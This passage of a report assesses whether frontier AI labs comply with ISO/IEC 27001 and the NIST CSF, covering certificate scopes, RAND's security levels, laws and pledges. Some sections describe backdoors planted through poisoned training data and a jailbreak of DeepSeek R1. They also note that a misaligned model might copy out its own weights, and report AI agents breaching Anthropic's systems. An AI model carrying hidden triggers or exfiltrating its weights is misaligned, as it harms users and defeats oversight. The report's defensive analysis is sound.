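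If a researcher at Google DeepMind copied a checkpoint into a folder that 500 colleagues can read, Google Cloud's certified systems would enforce that permission correctly. But the research unit decides whether 500 people are too many, and an audit would test that decision only if the unit were in scope.

Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued by an American certification body, names Microsoft Corporation and covers Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services. It is 21 pages long, so the statement "Microsoft is ISO 27001 certified" leaves out most of its detail. The copy comes from the website of Osotspa, a Thai drinks company, which suggests that ordinary businesses use these certificates to show that their suppliers are safe.

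That certificate expired on 17 June 2026. Microsoft has almost certainly renewed it, because the company had been registered since November 2011 and its cloud customers rely on the registration. Readers would probably learn little about the models that Microsoft trains for itself even from a current certificate, because a team that trains a model on Azure is in the same position as an outside customer.

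One company's certificate can also cover another developer's model. A copy of Anthropic's Claude on Vertex AI may fall within the scope of Google's certificate, because Google runs the service, while a checkpoint of Google's own Gemini on a research machine does not. A certificate applies to a management system rather than a lab, and in these cases Google and Microsoft have built those systems around what they sell.

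### Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI

The smaller developers publish less. Mistral, a French company, uses one sentence on its help page to say that it "complies with both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001/27701 frameworks", and invites readers to request the reports from its Trust Center. A company can comply without holding a certificate, but Mistral was answering a question about whether it is certified, and its answer begins with "Yes", so it most likely means that it has a certificate.

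Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, lists ISO 27001 in its trust centre and offers an "official certificate", but the listing doesn't include the scope. Most of the controls it describes on the same page are ordinary for a business that handles customers' data, such as separate systems for development and production, an inventory that staff review at least once a year, and annual penetration tests of the production environment by an outside firm. The page doesn't show whether Cohere's research systems have the same protection.

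The legal entity named on a certificate also matters. Cohere Inc and Cohere UK Ltd have separate certificates for Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government, and someone dealing with the British company would want the one issued to Cohere UK Ltd. The same applies to ISO/IEC 27001 when a developer does its research in one subsidiary and sells its products through another.

Cohere's *Putting security first* describes the Google data centres that hold its customers' data as compliant with ISO 27001. Google's compliance wouldn't by itself make Cohere certified, though many software firms make similar statements on their websites, and a buyer could mistake them for the firm's own certification. Cohere counts as certified because it also lists its own certificate.

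SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops the Grok models and is the only one of the seven developers with no public sign of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. In a developer FAQ last updated on 9 May 2026, xAI's *Security* page says the company complies with SOC 2 Type 2. SpaceXAI also advertises SOC 2 to business customers. A longer page, *Trust & Security*, which calls the company SpaceXSI, describes dozens of practices, from daily database backups to weekly scans for software flaws, but does not mention ISO/IEC 27001.

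An industry registry doesn't supply the missing information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a single entry for Grok, a questionnaire from January. Companies fill in this type of questionnaire themselves, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their controls.

SpaceXAI's public pages don't mention a certificate. Companies usually advertise a certificate once they have one, so this is some evidence that SpaceXAI has none. But a recent certificate could be on xAI's up-to-date list of certifications, which only customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement can see.

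### What developers say about the CSF

None of the security pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI described above mentions the CSF. Mistral's omission means very little, because its page is two sentences long. The omission is more significant for the others, which name several certificates and audit reports and could easily have added a sentence about following the CSF. Perhaps their customers don't ask for it, since the CSF comes with no certificate.

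Some developers do refer to other NIST publications, which are easy to confuse with the CSF:

- SpaceXSI says that it follows SP 800-63B, which gives rules for passwords and other ways of logging in.
- Anthropic said in a 2023 post on securing frontier models that it was implementing NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for writing software with fewer flaws. It wanted NIST to extend the framework to the development of AI models.
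- Anthropic says that it works with NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework.

Following any of these would help a company meet part of the CSF. The SSDF, for example, corresponds most directly to one of the CSF's 106 outcomes, the one on secure software development (PR.PS-06). It has little to do with guarding a data centre or recovering from an attack, so following it isn't evidence about a company's security programme as a whole.

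Listed companies can also make such a statement in Item 1C of their annual report, Form 10-K, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires them to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. This includes how they identify serious risks, whether they use outside assessors, and how their board oversees the work. The requirement began with financial years ending on or after 15 December 2023. Companies don't have to follow or name a framework, but many name the CSF.

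In Item 1C, companies commonly say that they use the CSF as a guide, then warn that this does not mean they meet any particular technical standard. The warning helps protect them if an investor sues after a breach. Saying that they use the CSF as a guide would satisfy the weakest definition of compliance, which requires only a public statement that the security programme follows the CSF.

Alphabet, which owns Google, has to file an Item 1C, as do Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. We have not checked their annual reports, so the status of all four under this reading is unknown. Even a clear statement from Alphabet would apply to the group as a whole, so it wouldn't establish whether Google DeepMind has a CSF Profile for its research network or what its targets are.

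In October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document that a company submits before selling shares to the public. The form doesn't call for an Item 1C, so any reference to the CSF in it would be voluntary. Once Anthropic starts filing annual reports, it will have to include Item 1C every year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and none concerns security standards. However, he skips much of the routine text, where a sentence about the CSF would probably be.

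### The count under the three readings

How many developers comply depends almost entirely on what compliance means:

| Reading | Developers with public evidence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for at least some products | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere | 6 of 7 |
| A certificate whose scope includes research systems and weights | none | 0 of 7 |
| A public statement that the security programme follows the CSF | none | 0 of 5 |

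The first count, 86%, is slightly lenient because it includes Microsoft, whose certificate had an expiry date in June 2026, and Mistral, which writes that it "complies". Leaving both out would reduce the count to 4 of 7, or 57%. But 86% is probably closer to the truth, because Microsoft had strong reasons to renew and Mistral was answering a question about certification.

The second count is based on public evidence, so the real number could be higher. It is most certain for OpenAI, which has published the scope of its certificate. Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere give no scope on the pages where they list the standard, so any of them could have had its research systems certified without the public knowing. But a lab that had done so would have good reason to mention it, since none of its rivals has made the same claim.

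The third count covers fewer developers because it uses only the five developers' security pages. It excludes Google and Microsoft, which are assessed from their annual reports instead. Anthropic's filing could raise the count from zero to one. This count is also the easiest of the three to change, because a developer could meet the criterion by adding a truthful sentence to its website.

At least six of the fifteen developers (40%) have public evidence of a certificate or of compliance. If all eight unchecked developers also turned out to have certificates, the count would rise to 14 (93%), which is every developer except SpaceXAI.

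## Would a compliant lab be safe from theft?

A lab that complies with ISO/IEC 27001 or the CSF is probably harder to steal from than one with no security programme, but it is not safe. Neither standard requires enough protection to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Even against ordinary criminals, nobody has established how much certification helps, because researchers have rarely compared breaches at certified and uncertified companies.

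### Evidence from other industries

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 since it appeared in 2005 has mostly covered why companies adopt it and what difficulties they have with it. *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 96 articles, books and chapters. Only about a quarter of the articles mentioned any outcome of certification, and only half of those gave evidence. Three articles focused on its impact, but none of them counted breaches. Two measured share prices, and the third argued from theory that certification could help companies that cooperate with their competitors.

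Later researchers have also mostly studied financial effects. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026), describe the results as mixed. Studies of 32 American companies and of 25 American and European ones found no gain in share prices from certification, while a study of 111 announcements found a rise. Another, of 143 companies listed in the US, found that certification was associated with higher profitability and labour productivity. These results have little bearing on theft, because investors can't see how well a company protects its data, and a certificate can raise profits just by helping the company make sales.

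One study, by Øyvind Toftegaard, analysed how certification affected the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid companies. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology summarises the results as a significant positive effect for small operators, an inconclusive one for medium-sized operators and a negative one for large operators. One guess is that a small company has to introduce basic safeguards to get certified, while a large one already has them and moves its specialists onto paperwork. A study of grid companies in one country is weak evidence about AI labs.

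All such comparisons are affected by self-selection, because companies usually decide for themselves whether to get certified. A well-run company is more likely to seek a certificate and also less likely to be breached, which makes certification look more effective than it is. Certification can also look less effective than it is, because some companies seek it when they have just had a breach or when criminals already target them. A company that starts keeping better logs will also discover intrusions it used to miss.

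*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites a study of US hospitals in which those that invested more in security tended to have more breaches. A second hospital study accounted for timing and found that hospitals that invested before they had a breach were less likely to have one later.

Gandal and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a government survey of Israeli businesses, which ran from July 2020 into the following spring. Companies reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had had to deal with a cyberattack in the past year. In the raw data, companies with more measures reported more attacks. The Israeli government had issued a set of security instructions in 2017. To separate cause from effect, the researchers compared companies that said they had fully implemented these instructions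 with companies that knew about them but had not.

The 384 full implementers used an average of 15.8 of the 20 measures, compared with 14.7 for the other 609 companies. Among the full implementers, 42% had handled an attack, compared with 49% of the others. If the extra measures explain the whole gap, each one lowered the risk by about six percentage points. The full analysis also adjusts for factors such as size, industry and use of cloud services. For the riskiest companies, which were large and sold online, adopting six basic measures cut the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that the manufacturer still supports.

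This is the best evidence here that ordinary safeguards work, but it has weaknesses. "Handling" an attack included responding to failed attempts, so the fall from 80% to 42% does not measure a fall in successful thefts. The method also assumes that implementing the instructions reduced incidents only through the measures that the survey counted. Companies that worked through more than 140 pages of government advice were probably more careful in other ways, and the analysis would attribute the benefits of that care to the measures. The survey also did not cover certificates, so it supports the use of controls that a certified company would often choose but does not show whether an audit adds to their effect.

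### South Korea's certificates

South Korea's ISMS-P certificate resembles an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but also covers personal data. The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that 263 companies held one in December 2025, and that 27 of them, about 10%, had suffered data breaches. None of the 27 had lost its certificate. Without a breach rate for similar uncertified companies, we can't tell whether certification reduces breaches.

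SK Telecom, a mobile operator that broke South Korea's data protection law, held a certificate that covered only customer services such as its membership scheme. Among AI developers that publish the scope of their certificates, the scope is narrow in the same way. The online retailer Coupang had a certificate for all its services, but a breach still affected 33.7 million of its customers. A wide scope gives auditors a reason to look at the right systems, but they can still miss a weakness that an intruder finds.

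Lee (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, concluded that the year's breaches showed that certification offered little reassurance. The government seems to have agreed. Under a reform described by the law firm Shin & Kim, certification becomes compulsory for some large organisations, and assessors must see systems working on site and try to break into them. The general rules for ISO/IEC 27001 audits do not require this kind of test.

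The Israeli results are somewhat encouraging for labs, which also face criminals who look for old software and weak passwords. But most companies in these studies had nothing that a foreign government would spend years trying to steal. For assessing security against governments, a scale designed for model weights is more useful than breach statistics.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and in government. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined a security level for each class:

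| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | multifactor authentication; a log of who opens the weights; a yearly internal review |
| SL2 | professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | weights kept only on servers; physical security keys; penetration tests by an outside firm |
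| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | no direct reading of weights, even by authorised staff; simulated attacks by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption of weights while chips use them |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

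Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable attacker may already have a way through any one of them. A state-sponsored group at SL4 can run more than 100 operations a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that a leading power cares about most. RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can stop them.

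The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and too disruptive. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

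### Where ordinary standards fall on the scale

Barrett and colleagues, whose Berkeley guidance recommends the CSF for protecting unreleased weights, say that RAND places NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent within SL3, and controls for high-impact systems within SL4. RAND does list SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive, unclassified government information, under SL3. Under SL4 it lists the FedRAMP High standards, which apply to cloud services where a breach would do severe harm. But each is only one of about 40 entries for its level, so a lab that met SP 800-171 in full and did nothing else on the list would be a long way from SL3.

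ISO/IEC 27001 and the CSF don't correspond to a fixed level on the scale, because each organisation decides how strong its protection should be. For example, RAND sorts its security measures in an appendix by the categories of the CSF's older version 1.1. The data security category includes 128-bit encryption of the weights at SL1, 256-bit encryption with the keys in a dedicated system at SL2, and a rule that researchers cannot make extra copies at SL3. A lab could stop at any of these levels and describe its work under the same CSF heading.

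Larkfield, the invented lab, would fare worse on RAND's scale than it did with its auditors. If its 30-day deadline for security updates applies to the systems that serve customers, it misses SL2, which allows 21 days. It also misses SL3 because 12 people can read the weights directly, while SL3 requires authorised staff to use them only through software that makes them hard to copy. Such software would still let researchers run and train the model, but not open the file. Larkfield does limit outgoing traffic, which RAND doesn't require until SL4, but this wouldn't make up for the gaps, since a thief can use any route that is still open.

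Most of what SL4 and SL5 add would be unusual in any certified company. At SL4, a lab vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' honesty and repeatedly tries to steal its own weights as a test. At SL5, it protects executives and others who handle sensitive material, buys software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources or makes its own, and gives security strong priority over keeping its services running. RAND compares the required protection with that for the US government's most sensitive secrets. An organisation could choose any of these measures under ISO/IEC 27001 or the CSF, but neither requires them.

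RAND also criticises flexible frameworks more broadly, including the CSF. When organisations set their own requirements, they can reach "wildly different" ideas of what good security means. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but not when a failure could harm society. It also warns that a company can follow a framework's instructions and remain insecure. The alternative, a fixed list of requirements, can distract a company from its particular risks, and RAND says its own security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

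The vulnerability of critical infrastructure, whose operators were the CSF's original users, offers some support for RAND's concern. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt such infrastructure, and concludes that the sector's requirements and resources are not enough to keep foreign nations out reliably. Many operators use the CSF voluntarily and to different degrees, so this isn't a clean test of the framework, but it does show that a sector can have a respected framework for years and remain vulnerable to attacks by states.

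### Preparing for the most capable states

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The work has to begin years earlier because constructing a shielded building or redesigning a chip takes longer than six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists lab decision-makers, data-centre operators and chip providers among the participants.

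The task force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes the attacker in far more detail than ISO/IEC 27001 does. It describes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing access and infrastructure. Labs would keep their most important weights in "weight enclaves", which are small, isolated parts of a network that already has no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the lab had tested and signed. Anything too large for the enclave's deliberately slow connection would have to leave on encrypted disks.

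This design would make some current ways of working very difficult. Labs that spread one training run over several sites need to exchange large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training might be impossible if the data has to be carried on disks. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates by disk once a day.

Other problems are outside a lab's control. AI chips on sale today do not fully meet the draft's requirements, and their makers' security claims exclude attackers who can physically handle the chip. The draft has five grades of staff vetting, with interviews of the employee and their referees at the upper grades, but it leaves open whether a private company can ever vet people well enough without government help. An excellent ISO/IEC 27001 audit could show that a lab follows its vetting policy, but the lab would still lack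 access to a government's intelligence files.

Labs had a long way to go when this work started. In FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, published in May 2025, a co-lead of the task force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker noted that labs don't publish this information, so the estimate is one well-placed person's impression, now more than a year old.

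Two other groups have looked for the gaps that general standards leave in AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. It names capable states and sophisticated insiders as the threat. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) analyses threats and security gaps in purpose-built AI infrastructure. NIST published it as a draft in July and took comments until late September.

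### Tampering that leaves the weights in place

An attacker may want to change a model instead of stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that this danger gets too little attention. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their services available, and RAND's report covers how to keep weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent guide to protecting a model's integrity. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever its input contains a secret phrase, and a future one might pursue the attacker's interests without a trigger.

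Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to work mainly through training data. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes, up to 13 billion weights. They infer that a small number of documents could affect a model of any size. Frontier models are far larger than those tested, so this is a long extrapolation, but a model in public use has already been affected through its training data. In 2025, a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

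ISO/IEC 27001 and the CSF both cover integrity, so they partly address data poisoning. A lab can restrict who edits its training data, record every change and check that nobody has altered the finished file. These controls would help against an employee who slips in bad examples. They would do little about poisoned web pages that the lab downloads and trains on in the normal way, because the lab would have made the file itself and it would pass every check for unauthorised changes.

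The lab would have to examine the data and the model to find the hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing both, and monitoring the model in use in case the examination misses something. They want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance, and the government to organise exercises in which specialists try to poison frontier models. Such guidance would be useful, but methods for detecting this kind of tampering are still weak. Thiergart and colleagues, who would require labs to isolate and screen all outside data, call reliable detection an open research problem.

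Integrity also matters for theft, because a lab needs to protect its weights from its own models as well as from people. Labs increasingly let AI agents work on their systems, and the SL5 draft treats a compromised or misaligned model as a kind of insider that might try to copy its own weights out. The draft's isolated networks would make that harder, although the first version has no measures specifically for misaligned models.

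### Incidents at AI companies

There are too few public incidents to tell whether certified labs are safer, but they show that a certified company can still suffer a theft. In one case RAND cites, Microsoft confirmed in March 2022 that a hacker group had stolen some of its source code. Microsoft had been registered under ISO/IEC 27001 for more than ten years by then, but the registration was for its online services, so it does not show that auditors had examined the systems that held the stolen code.

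RAND also mentions at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of weights, which is consistent with these leaks because both companies had already given copies to outsiders. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before someone posted it online, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Meta had at one point publicised an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for Workplace, its office communication service, but that certificate did not cover who could download LLaMA. Mistral was less than a year old and is unlikely to have been certified. A certificate for either company's own servers would not have stopped the leak, because it came from someone who had been allowed to have the file.

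Two incidents in October 2026 involved companies that list ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. In one, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that it had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

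Anthropic's certificate probably covers the systems that serve Claude to business customers, so salary records and office messages may well be outside its scope. The customers' details are harder to explain this way, because protecting customer information is the main reason buyers ask for a certificate. Both standards deal at length with suppliers, so the intrusion exploited a weakness in an area they cover. Culot and colleagues report that poor understanding of outside dependencies is a common reason ISO/IEC 27001 programmes fail.

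In the same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights. A meeting room is not obviously part of any product that OpenAI lists under its certificate. Even if auditors had visited the building, they would have checked entry controls and staff screening, which an employee has normally already passed. At SL3, RAND recommends searching premises regularly for unauthorised devices.

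Neither company reported that anyone had reached its weights. The weights could have been better protected than office systems, or the people involved could have wanted something else. Successful thefts by states may also stay hidden for years, so a list of known incidents may leave out the attackers who matter most.

### Whether the standards help

Supporters of the standards, such as Ee and colleagues, mostly see them as a starting point and think developers should add stricter measures. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft on NIST's existing controls partly so that organisations already using those controls could adopt it easily. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, but agreed overwhelmingly that modern, well-implemented foundations matter, because a security team needs them before it can attempt anything more ambitious.

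The inventory is probably the most valuable routine work for a lab. An extra, less secure copy of the data is one of the 38 routes on RAND's list, and a lab can't guard a copy it has forgotten. RAND makes control of every copy part of SL2 for this reason. Assigned duties also help, because somebody has to be responsible for closing an account or answering an alarm at night. An outside audit makes it harder for managers to postpone this work indefinitely, even if the auditors see only a sample of it.

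Critics mainly complain that a company can do the paperwork without improving its security. Culot and colleagues cite research describing some adoption as "cosmetic and not substantial", and a report of companies that put in as little effort as they could. They also found complaints that ISO/IEC 27001 sets goals without specifying how to meet them, so much depends on the skill of whoever is in charge. Employees may also resist the standard, especially when an outsider has imposed it. At a lab, researchers could work around a slow approval process and create the untracked copies it was meant to prevent.

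RAND's objection to self-set requirements is more serious for frontier labs, because it applies even when everyone is diligent. Larkfield did its paperwork honestly, but its chief executive still accepted a sizeable risk that a foreign state would steal the weights. Better auditors would not have changed that decision. An outside party, such as a regulator or a large customer, would have to limit how much risk the lab could accept.

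The evidence favours the supporters on basic security and the critics on more advanced security. A young lab with shared passwords and no list of its models would gain a lot from preparing for certification. A lab already at SL2 would gain much less from another certificate for a customer product, and its security team's time would probably be better spent removing direct access to the weights.

The two approaches can also be combined. Larkfield could write RAND's rule against direct reading of weights into its risk treatment plan, and its auditors would then hold it to the rule, as they would to a stricter risk threshold. But Larkfield could drop the rule from the plan whenever following it became inconvenient.

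## Does any law, contract or pledge oblige labs to comply?

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a lab to hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or follow the CSF. Lawmakers have mostly written their own security requirements or asked labs to explain how they use "standards" in general. The requests for ISO/IEC 27001 by name come from customers, who usually care more about their own data than about the lab's model weights.

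### European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and they can show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirement by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

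Under that part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a lab first names the attackers it intends to stop. These have to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The lab then adopts measures to meet this goal. An appendix lists 25 of them, including:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds weights;
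- encryption of stored weights with at least 256-bit security;
- a check at least every six months on which people and software have access;
- background checks on anyone who could get access to unreleased weights;
- checks for tampering in the training data.

A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The report also describes how far the lab's security measures "align with relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". The example given is RAND's report on model weights, not ISO/IEC 27001 or the CSF. A certificate with a suitable scope could still count as evidence of alignment.

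The code is stricter than ISO/IEC 27001 in two ways. It sets a minimum list of attackers to defend against, and it covers the weights and the infrastructure throughout a model's life, so a lab can't leave its research systems out. But the lab decides whether to include foreign intelligence services among the attackers it "expects", and the code requires independent security reviews only if the lab's own expertise is inadequate. The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief could download the better model.

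Another European law comes closer to ISO/IEC 27001. In October 2024 the Commission adopted a regulation that sets out detailed requirements under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. The regulation's preamble names ISO/IEC 27001 as one of the standards on which those requirements are based. Like the standard, the regulation requires a security policy, a risk assessment, a risk treatment plan, controls on suppliers and regular reviews, but it does not require certification.

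The regulation covers cloud companies, data-centre operators and several other kinds of digital business, but not AI developers as such. For a lab like Larkfield, it would mainly affect the companies that supply its cluster. A lab that sells access to its models online might itself count as a cloud provider, depending on how national regulators interpret the definition.

Britain has no equivalent law for AI labs. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government wrote it partly as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body, which would set baseline requirements for AI systems in general.

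### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Both ISO/IEC 27001 and the CSF would qualify, but the law doesn't name either. Since a developer only has to describe its approach, it could presumably reject both and explain why.

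SB 53 has a separate requirement for model weights. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the framework must also cover practices to secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law lets the developer decide how strong those practices should be.

The developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab writes in its framework that it follows the voluntary CSF for its research network, that statement becomes a legal commitment. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lab to leave the statement out, or to make it so vague that nobody could prove a breach.

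Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor at least visits every year, though the audit may not cover the relevant part of the company.

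New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the two laws' language on safety frameworks, including the reference to national standards, as the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also lists the duty to secure unreleased weights.

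For security, the New York and California laws differ mainly in who can write further rules. New York's amended act gives broad rulemaking powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department's rules for banks and insurers include specific measures such as multifactor authentication and penetration tests. It could write similar rules for AI labs or recognise an existing standard. California's law is less likely to become more precise without new legislation.

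Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three federal laws that would go further, but none had passed by early December 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would place heavier duties on larger developers and require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a licensed organisation would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and risk controls are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".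 Unlike an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, this assessment would let an outsider question how much risk the company had accepted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that a later version of the bill, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which its sponsors released on 19 November. The announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations and create emergency powers over dangerous models. According to Transformer, it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. In the announcement, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor –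 not a ceiling", meaning that states could demand more.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, Transformer reports. The regulator could ask how well the developer protects the model's weights, and might accept an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as partial evidence. But a security check at release would come late, because thieves can steal the weights as soon as training produces a valuable model.

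### China's own standards

Chinese labs work under separate rules. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which grades systems from 1 to 5 by how much harm a failure could do to citizens, public order or national security. Operators register systems at level 2 and above with the police. Outside assessors test level 3 systems every year. The scheme's main standard, GB/T 22239, lists controls for each level.

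The scheme has one advantage over ISO/IEC 27001 for protecting weights. Harm to the public determines the level, so a company can't choose a low one just because it could survive a breach itself. How well this works for a training cluster depends on whether officials see stolen weights as a threat to national security or as the company's own loss.

China also has a standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. It deals mostly with training data, the content that models produce and the safety of the service, and only partly with theft. China has adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 22080. A Chinese lab may well want that certificate too, but mainly to sell to businesses that ask for it.

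### Why contracts favour products

Suppose a hospital group wants to use Larkfield's model to summarise patient records. It asks for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the service, prompt notice of any breach and the latest audit report, and Larkfield will lose the sale if it refuses. But the hospital group doesn't ask about checkpoints or researchers' access to the weights, because theft of the weights wouldn't expose patients' records. The group might benefit from the theft if it led to a cheaper copy of the model.

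Larkfield could satisfy the hospital with the narrow scope it rejected earlier. Adding the cluster to that scope would probably win no extra customers, which helps explain why real developers' published scopes leave out research systems.

In US federal purchasing, FedRAMP assesses individual cloud services using controls from NIST SP 800-53, not ISO/IEC 27001. A lab that wants to sell to an agency therefore has to secure the service that handles the agency's data, but its research network can stay outside the assessment. Agencies have to use the CSF, but that requirement does not extend to every company that sells to them.

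A standard clause in US defence contracts likewise requires contractors to protect certain defence information on their own systems, usually by meeting the requirements in SP 800-171. The duty applies to the government's information, so it would not normally cover weights that a lab trained on public data with its own money, although it might cover a version trained on defence documents.

A buyer could change this by requiring protection of the model weights in its contract. Anthropic makes such demands of the companies that host its models, but in that case the customer owns the weights. Most customers of AI labs have neither the bargaining power nor a reason to do the same. A large government buyer has both, especially if it depends on a model for military or intelligence work and worries that someone might tamper with it.

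### What labs have pledged

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, and to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. They would give access only to people whose jobs required it and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments did not mention ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

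At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies repeated the promise to protect unreleased weights and agreed to publish safety policies. Four more joined later, according to METR. The pledges carried no penalties, but they led to documents that outsiders can read and compare.

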